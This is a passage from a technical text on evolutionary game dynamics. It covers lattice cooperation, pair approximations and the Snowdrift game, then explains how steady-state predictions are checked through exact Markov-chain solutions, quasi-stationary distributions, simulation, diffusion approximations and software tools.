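This lets us work out when a few cooperators can spread among defectors if there is almost no noise. Since cooperators are rare, a defector next to a cooperator has no other cooperating neighbour and earns b. The cooperator has three other neighbours, each of whom cooperates with probability q, and earns k, the number of them who cooperate. For b between 1 and 2, the cooperator earns more than the defector if k is 2 or 3, which has probability 3q² − 2q³. Cooperators spread if this probability is above one half, which happens when q is above one half.

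The value of q changes as cooperators spread or retreat. Each time a defector switches, there is one more cooperator and one more pair of cooperating neighbours. Each time a cooperator switches, there is one fewer cooperator and k fewer pairs. There are 2q pairs per cooperator, so q stays constant when

average change in pairs = 2q · average change in cooperators.

q settles at 0.60 unless the cooperators start out almost completely isolated. At that value, cooperators win 65 percent of their contests with neighbouring defectors, so they spread. If b is above 2, a cooperator wins only when all three of its other neighbours cooperate, so q always falls to zero and cooperators die out.

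The pair approximation puts the threshold at b = 2 for vanishing noise, as Szabó and colleagues also found. The mean-field equation puts it at 1, which happens to be correct for the square lattice in this limit. At K = 0.4, the same calculation with the S-shaped rule gives a threshold of about 1.57 for rare cooperators, compared with 1.07 in the simulations. The pair approximation correctly predicts that cooperation can survive but greatly overestimates the range of b in which it does.

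The error comes from loops in the lattice. In the two-by-two block, the defector in the notch was dangerous because it had two cooperating neighbours, both of which were also neighbours of the same cooperator in the block. The pair approximation leaves out such notches because it treats a rare cooperator's surroundings as a tree, whose branches never meet. Szabó and colleagues expect the approximation to be more accurate on networks without short loops.

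On the square lattice, larger clusters give better results. With clusters of three by three sites, the threshold at K = 0.4 is 1.066, within 1 percent of the simulated value. But this method also fails close to the threshold. The share of cooperators there is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.58, as in models of an epidemic about to die out, whereas the three-by-three version predicts a straight-line decline. The few remaining cooperators live in scattered colonies that move, merge and split, and correlations extend over ever longer distances, so no cluster of fixed size can include them all.

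### When neighbours reduce cooperation

*Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, by Szabó and Tőke, uses an earlier version of the lattice model in which players also play against themselves. This gives every cooperator an extra point and reverses the comparison. With K = 0.5, cooperators and defectors coexisted for b between 1.269 and 1.664, a much wider range than without the extra point.

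But the extra point also changes the mean-field prediction. If a player's other four opponents were drawn at random from the population, cooperators would earn 4x + 1 and defectors 4bx. For b above 1.25, this gives a stable mixture with x = 1/(4(b − 1)), so cooperators never die out. In the simulations with K = 0.5, they die out at b = 1.664, where the mean-field share is still 38 percent. At b = 1.4 and K = 0.1, cooperators made up 51.5 percent of the lattice, against 62.5 percent in the mean-field equation. Fixed neighbours therefore reduce cooperation in this version, although the model was meant to show how they help it.

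Fixed neighbours also change the steady state in the Snowdrift game, which has the structure of Hawk–Dove. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and getting home is worth 1 to each. Clearing the road costs c, which they share if both shovel. In a well-mixed population, the stable share of cooperators is (1 − c)/(1 − c/2). Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that spatial structure reduces this share for a wide range of costs and eliminates cooperation when the cost is high.

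In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator earns 1 − c per game while defectors earn almost nothing, so cooperation spreads. On a square lattice with four neighbours, a lone cooperator earns 4(1 − c), but each defector next to it earns 1. If c is above 3/4, these defectors earn more than the cooperator, and they are the only players it can influence. At c = 3/4, the mean-field equation still predicts 40 percent cooperators.

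In the Snowdrift game, compact groups do not help cooperators much when the cost c is high. A cooperator on the straight edge of a large group earns 4 − 2.5c, while a defector in a notch, with two cooperating neighbours, earns 2, so the defector does better when c is above 0.8. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 1.05, the cooperator on the edge earns 3 and the defector in the notch only 2.1. Clustering protects cooperators from defectors in both games, but in the Snowdrift game it also keeps them away from the defectors among whom a rare cooperator would do best.

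## How steady-state predictions are checked numerically

On a lattice, the mean-field equation was wrong at every population size, and simulations revealed the error. In other models, a modeller can solve the random process exactly or simulate it, and compare the result with the mean-field equation's rest point. Either method can appear to confirm a false prediction.

### Solving the whole chain

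With two strategies, the product formula gives the exact stationary distribution. With three or more, the population can circulate through its states, and the formula usually fails. The modeller then has to solve a system of balance equations, one for each state, that set the probability flowing into the state equal to the probability flowing out.

For three strategies there are (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 states, or 5,151 with 100 players. The matrix of transition probabilities has about 26.5 million entries, but a single switch can lead to at most six other states, so only about 36,000 entries are nonzero. A solver that stores only those entries handles the problem easily. With 100 players, the number of states rises to 176,851 for four strategies and 4.6 million for five. On a network, the state must also record which player uses which strategy, so even two strategies can produce 2ᴺ states.

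In *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019) compared exact methods with simulation for the Moran process. The balance equations determine the steady-state probabilities only up to a common factor, so the researchers set the value for one state to 1, solve for the others and rescale them all to sum to 1. They warn that strong selection can produce numbers too large or too small for the computer. In the Stag Hunt with 400 logit players, for example, the population is at all Hare about 10³⁴⁸ times as often as at all Stag, but the largest number ordinary computer arithmetic can represent is about 10³⁰⁸. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying ratios avoids the problem.

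An exact stationary distribution can still be misleading, because the population may take a long time to reach it. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, calculated this *mixing time* for two-strategy games with mutation. They defined it as the time until the distance to the stationary distribution fell to one quarter, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. When payoffs mattered more, the mixing time fell in games with a stable mixture and rose in coordination games, where it also grew exponentially with N.

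In the Stag Hunt with 200 logit players who all start at Stag, the distance is almost exactly the probability that they are still there. The distance takes about 540 million units of time to fall to one quarter, but almost no time if the players start at Hare.

*When the mean is not enough* (2015) describes the same two stages in a coordination game with very rare mutations. The distribution quickly approaches an intermediate one, which reflects the chance that each strategy takes over first, and then slowly moves to the stationary one. For most purposes, the time to reach the intermediate distribution is more useful than the time to reach the stationary one.

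### Iterating the chain among survivors

If players can only copy each other, the useful distribution to compute is the quasi-stationary one. A short loop finds it by starting with any distribution over the mixed states, applying the transition probabilities once, deleting the probability that has reached an absorbing state, rescaling the rest to add up to one, and repeating these steps on the result.

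With four copying players in the symmetric Hawk–Dove game, starting from two Hawks, the probabilities of one, two and three Hawks settle at 32, 36 and 32 percent after about ten rounds of the loop. Each further round deletes 4.5 percent of the total, so the mixture lasts 1/0.045, or about 22, clock rings on average.

*Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* uses the equivalent matrix calculation. The fraction that survives each round is the largest eigenvalue λ of the transition matrix without its absorbing states, and the lifetime is 1/(1 − λ). For the Battle of the Sexes, this lifetime agreed with the average extinction time in simulations with 100,000 runs from each mixed state.

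The formula fails when the mixture lasts very long. With 200 copying players, λ differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²⁵, and a computer that carries 16 digits rounds it to exactly 1. Adding up the probability that flows out of the states next to the edges is safer.

Without the deletion step, the same loop converges to the stationary distribution, but sometimes very slowly. For 200 hunters who start at Stag, the distribution settles near 97.6 percent Stag within a few units of time. After that, each round moves only about 10⁻¹¹ of the probability towards Hare, so a program that stops when the distribution hardly changes will stop too soon and report the wrong answer.

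### What simulated runs can establish

Simulation works for models of any size. The usual procedure is to start several runs from different states, discard the initial period of each so that the starting point no longer matters, and average over the rest.

How much of the start of a simulation to discard can be estimated from the rate at which deviations shrink under the mean dynamic. For the logit players in Hawk–Dove, the rate is 2.78, so ten units of time are plenty. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with mutation, it is 0.016, so several hundred units are necessary. But these rates describe only the return to the nearest attractor. If there are several attractors, discarding an initial period does not remove the influence of the starting point.

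Comparing the time average from one run with the average over many runs can show that the runs are too short. If 1,000 pedestrians start evenly split between two sides, the share on a given side, averaged over runs, stays at one half, while each run settles near 20 or 80 percent. The two averages differ because no run is long enough to reach both levels.

To estimate the stationary distribution, Hindersin and colleagues run a simulation until the distribution of visited states barely changes between checkpoints. This worked for most of their parameters but failed badly in a coordination game with strong selection, where a single run almost never crossed between the two sides. They suggest averaging several runs that start from random points or near the unstable rest point. That helps in their example because its two strategies are symmetric. In our Stag Hunt, about 23 percent of uniformly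 random starting points lead to Stag, so the average would give Stag a weight of about 23 percent, whereas the true weight for 200 players is around 10⁻¹⁷³. Varying the starting point can show which attractors exist, but not how much time the population spends at each.

Hindersin and colleagues choose the number of runs to be 99 percent sure that an estimated probability p is within ε of the true value. Their rule requires p(1 − p)/(0.01ε²) runs, which is 1,600 for p = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. That margin of ten percentage points is too wide to be useful for rare events. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone TFT player took over from 99 defectors with a probability of 1.9 percent, and estimating that to within a tenth of its value takes 516,000 runs by this rule. The rule is very cautious, and a normal approximation gives about 34,000.

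Absorbing states cause another problem, because fewer runs remain unabsorbed as time passes. When ten players copy one another, both strategies last for 35 units of time on average, so after 350 units only about one run in 22,000 still has both.

### A false confirmation

Suppose a modeller tests whether the Stag rest point at 97.6 percent describes the long run for 200 logit hunters. The modeller starts them all at Stag and simulates 100,000 units of time, or 20 million revisions. The share of stag hunters averages within 0.1 percentage points of the prediction, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as the variance formula predicts. Ten more runs from the same start give the same result.

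The population would take about 390 million time units on average to leave Stag, so the chance of seeing it leave in any one run is about 1 in 3,900. Repeating the runs with 400 and 800 hunters makes the check more misleading, because agreement with the rest point improves while the chance of seeing a departure falls further.

Starting some runs at all Hare would reveal a second persistent state. The modeller can find out which state dominates by measuring waiting times in populations small enough to leave a state during a run. The average wait at Stag is 110 units for 20 hunters and 1,300 for 50. A straight line through the logarithms of these two waits predicts about 300 million units for 200 hunters, close to the exact 390 million. Populations that start at Hare do not leave it even with 20 hunters. If a run of a million units contains no departure from Hare, Stag's long-run share with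 20 hunters is probably at most a few parts in ten thousand.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2018), in *An Introduction to ABED*, applied the same idea to Rock–Paper–Scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win and −1 for a loss, where imitation without experimentation must eventually eliminate two strategies. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of several population sizes N from 50 to 200. The average logarithm of the time until the first strategy disappeared was close to linear in N, as large-population theory predicts.

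### Changing the population size

If a rest point is correct for large populations, the gap between it and the average state should shrink like 1/N, and the spread around it like 1/√N. In the best-known test of this kind, Traulsen and colleagues (2005) simulated pairwise comparison and the Moran process a million times each, for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. They started from 10 percent defectors and recorded the share of defectors when the corresponding equation predicts 50 percent. Both the average deviation and the variance fell like 1/N.

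Under pairwise comparison, that moment comes after about 7.3 units of time, so the result confirms the equation over a finite period but not in the long run. The equation predicts that defectors always take over, but in a population of 20 that starts with two defectors, chance eliminates them about a quarter of the time. With 200 players and 20 initial defectors, this happens about four times in a million.

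The test needed so many runs because the gap is much smaller than the noise. For the logit players in Hawk–Dove, the gap is 0.068/N and the standard deviation is 0.28/√N. Making the gap three times the sampling error takes about 156N independent observations, or 156,000 for a population of 1,000. With a fixed number of runs, the measured gap eventually shrinks like 1/√N instead of 1/N, because it is almost entirely sampling error.

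The spread is easier to measure. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm compared the predicted standard deviation with simulations of Hawk–Dove players who copy anyone with a better single result.

| Players | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Simulated | 0.113 | 0.037 | 0.011 |

In their Rock–Paper–Scissors game, simulations with 250 and 1,000 players gave a spread 5 to 9 percent larger than predicted. With 5,000 players, the distribution was close to the predicted bell curve.

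Even a perfect match with the equation over short periods does not show how a model will behave in the long run, because models with the same equation can have different amounts of noise. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm simulated 500 players of standard Rock–Paper–Scissors under a proportional imitation rule, with two ways of matching players that both give the replicator equation as the mean dynamic. When every player met the whole population, 84 of 100 runs were still cycling after 1,000 units of time. When players compared the results of single matches, only one strategy was left by then in 85 of 100 runs.

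The mutation rate is worth varying for the same reason. In a five-strategy game from the same work, each strategy earns 1 against the one before it and nothing against the others, and the mean-field equation has a stable cycle. With a mutation probability of 0.001, a population of 1,000 followed that cycle almost perfectly. At 0.0001, lost strategies took so long to reappear that the cycle broke down, though the equation is almost the same at both rates.

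### Averages that hide the shape

The average state can agree with a rest point that the population rarely visits. In the simplest example, Traulsen and colleagues calculated the stationary distribution for two strategies under chance and mutation alone. If the mutation rate is below 1/(N + 2), the population spends most of its time near one edge or the other. At exactly that rate, all states are equally likely, and above it the distribution peaks in the middle. The mean is one half in all three cases.

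A histogram of the visited states clearly shows when there are two peaks. Cycles are harder to see because the time average and the average over runs agree, with both at the centre. In two dimensions, a cycle may appear as a dip in the middle of the histogram. In a simulation of the Battle of the Sexes, *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* tracked the angle of the population state around the even split and found that it grew steadily with time, which showed that the population was circling. The power spectrum used for quasi-cycles shows the same thing when the circling is less regular.

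### Diffusion and rare events

The diffusion approximation keeps the average motion and variance of a finite population's jumps but treats the noise as normally distributed. This can make the estimated lifetime of a mixture far too short, as in the Hawk–Dove example with copying players.

The error comes from the rate at which the probability changes between neighbouring states. Exactly, its logarithm changes by about ln(up/down) per step. Under the diffusion, it changes by

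2(up − down)/(up + down).

The diffusion approximation replaces ln(up/down), where up and down are the probabilities of a step in each direction, with 2(up − down)/(up + down). If up is 10 percent larger than down, the exact value is 0.0953 and the approximation is 0.0952. If up is three times as large, they are 1.10 and 1.00. Near a rest point, up and down are nearly equal, so the diffusion describes ordinary fluctuations well. But to lose a strategy, the population has to make a long series of steps against strong average motion. The errors add up over a number of steps proportional to N, and the predicted waiting time is off by roughly the exponential of their sum.

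*Extinction times for birth-death processes*, by Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, tests the diffusion approximation on an epidemic model in which infected people recover and can catch the disease again. The mean-field equation predicts a steady number of infections if the disease is contagious enough, but in a finite population the disease eventually dies out. With 1,000 people, the diffusion estimate of how long that takes could be about ten million times too short.

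They found that the diffusion gives the right extinction time only if the ratio of the upward rate to the downward rate differs from 1 by less than about N^(−1/3) along the whole path to extinction. This limit is 10 percent for 1,000 people and 1 percent for a million, so the approximation gets worse for extinction as the population grows, even though it gets better for ordinary fluctuations. Adjusting the diffusion to give the right exponent does not fix the problem, because the factor multiplying the exponential is then wrong.

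An earlier numerical check seemed to support the diffusion estimate for a related population model. Doering and colleagues point out that all the examples in that check were close to the threshold where the population can barely sustain itself, and that the approximation is accurate there.

A cruder version also treats the motion as linear and the noise as constant around the rest point. *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection* (Mobilia and Assaf, 2009) showed that this version is reliable only if the selection strength w is well below 1/√N. In a coordination game with N = 100 players, its estimate of a rare strategy's chance of taking over was off by about 7 percent at w = 0.1 and by an exponentially large factor at w = 0.75. The path costs that Sandholm and Staudigl analysed avoid these errors because they are computed from the full distribution of jumps.

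Diffusion simulations can also fail for purely numerical reasons. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* reports that with seasonal payoffs the simulated shares often left the range between 0 and 1, and with 400 players even time steps of 0.00001 did not prevent this.

### Software

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm describe ABED, a free program that runs in NetLogo, a platform for simulating individual agents. The user chooses the game, the population size, the revision rule, the number of matches used to compute each payoff and the mutation rate, and can change most of these during a run. NetLogo's BehaviorSpace tool repeats runs over many parameter values and records the results. ABED has versions for one and two populations, but all matching is random, so it cannot simulate agents playing on a lattice.

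The same authors list programs for other tasks. Dynamo and EvoDyn-3s plot solutions of mean dynamics, BIRDS simulates finite populations, and PDToolbox does both. Hindersin and colleagues published their code for exact calculations with the Moran process.

The NetLogo model in *Mean Dynamics* draws the solution of the equation over the simulated population as the simulation runs. It solves the equation by the Euler method, which moves in a straight line for a short time h (0.05 in its examples) and then recalculates the direction. This works well for the coordination game shown there, but in a game with closed loops the computed solution drifts outwards, as the learners who updated in discrete steps did. In standard Rock–Paper–Scissors under proportional imitation, a computed solution near the centre would double its distance from the centre in about 330 units of time, although the true solution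 never moves away. Solving again with h halved shows whether a spiral comes from the equation or from the Euler method.

### An order of work

1. Write down the switching probabilities for every state, including how many matches lie behind each payoff. Mark the absorbing states, and check whether any shock hits many players at once.
2. Solve the mean dynamic from many starting points with two different step sizes, and list all the rest points and cycles.
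3. Decide how much time matters in the application, measured in revisions per player.
4. Solve the chain exactly for the largest population that is feasible. Use the stationary distribution if players can reach every state, and the quasi-stationary distribution and its lifetime if some states are absorbing.
5. Calculate or simulate how long the population stays near each attractor at several population sizes, and extrapolate the logarithm of that time to the size of interest. Do not take it from a diffusion unless up and down are nearly equal along the whole path.
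6. Simulate the actual population size from a point near every attractor and from the edges. Compare histograms and paths with the prediction before comparing averages.
7. Repeat at three or more population sizes, with enough runs to separate a gap of order 1/N from the sampling error.
8. Compare the time from step 3 with the waits from step 5. If it is much shorter, use the attractor that the population reaches first, and if it is much longer, use the stationary distribution.
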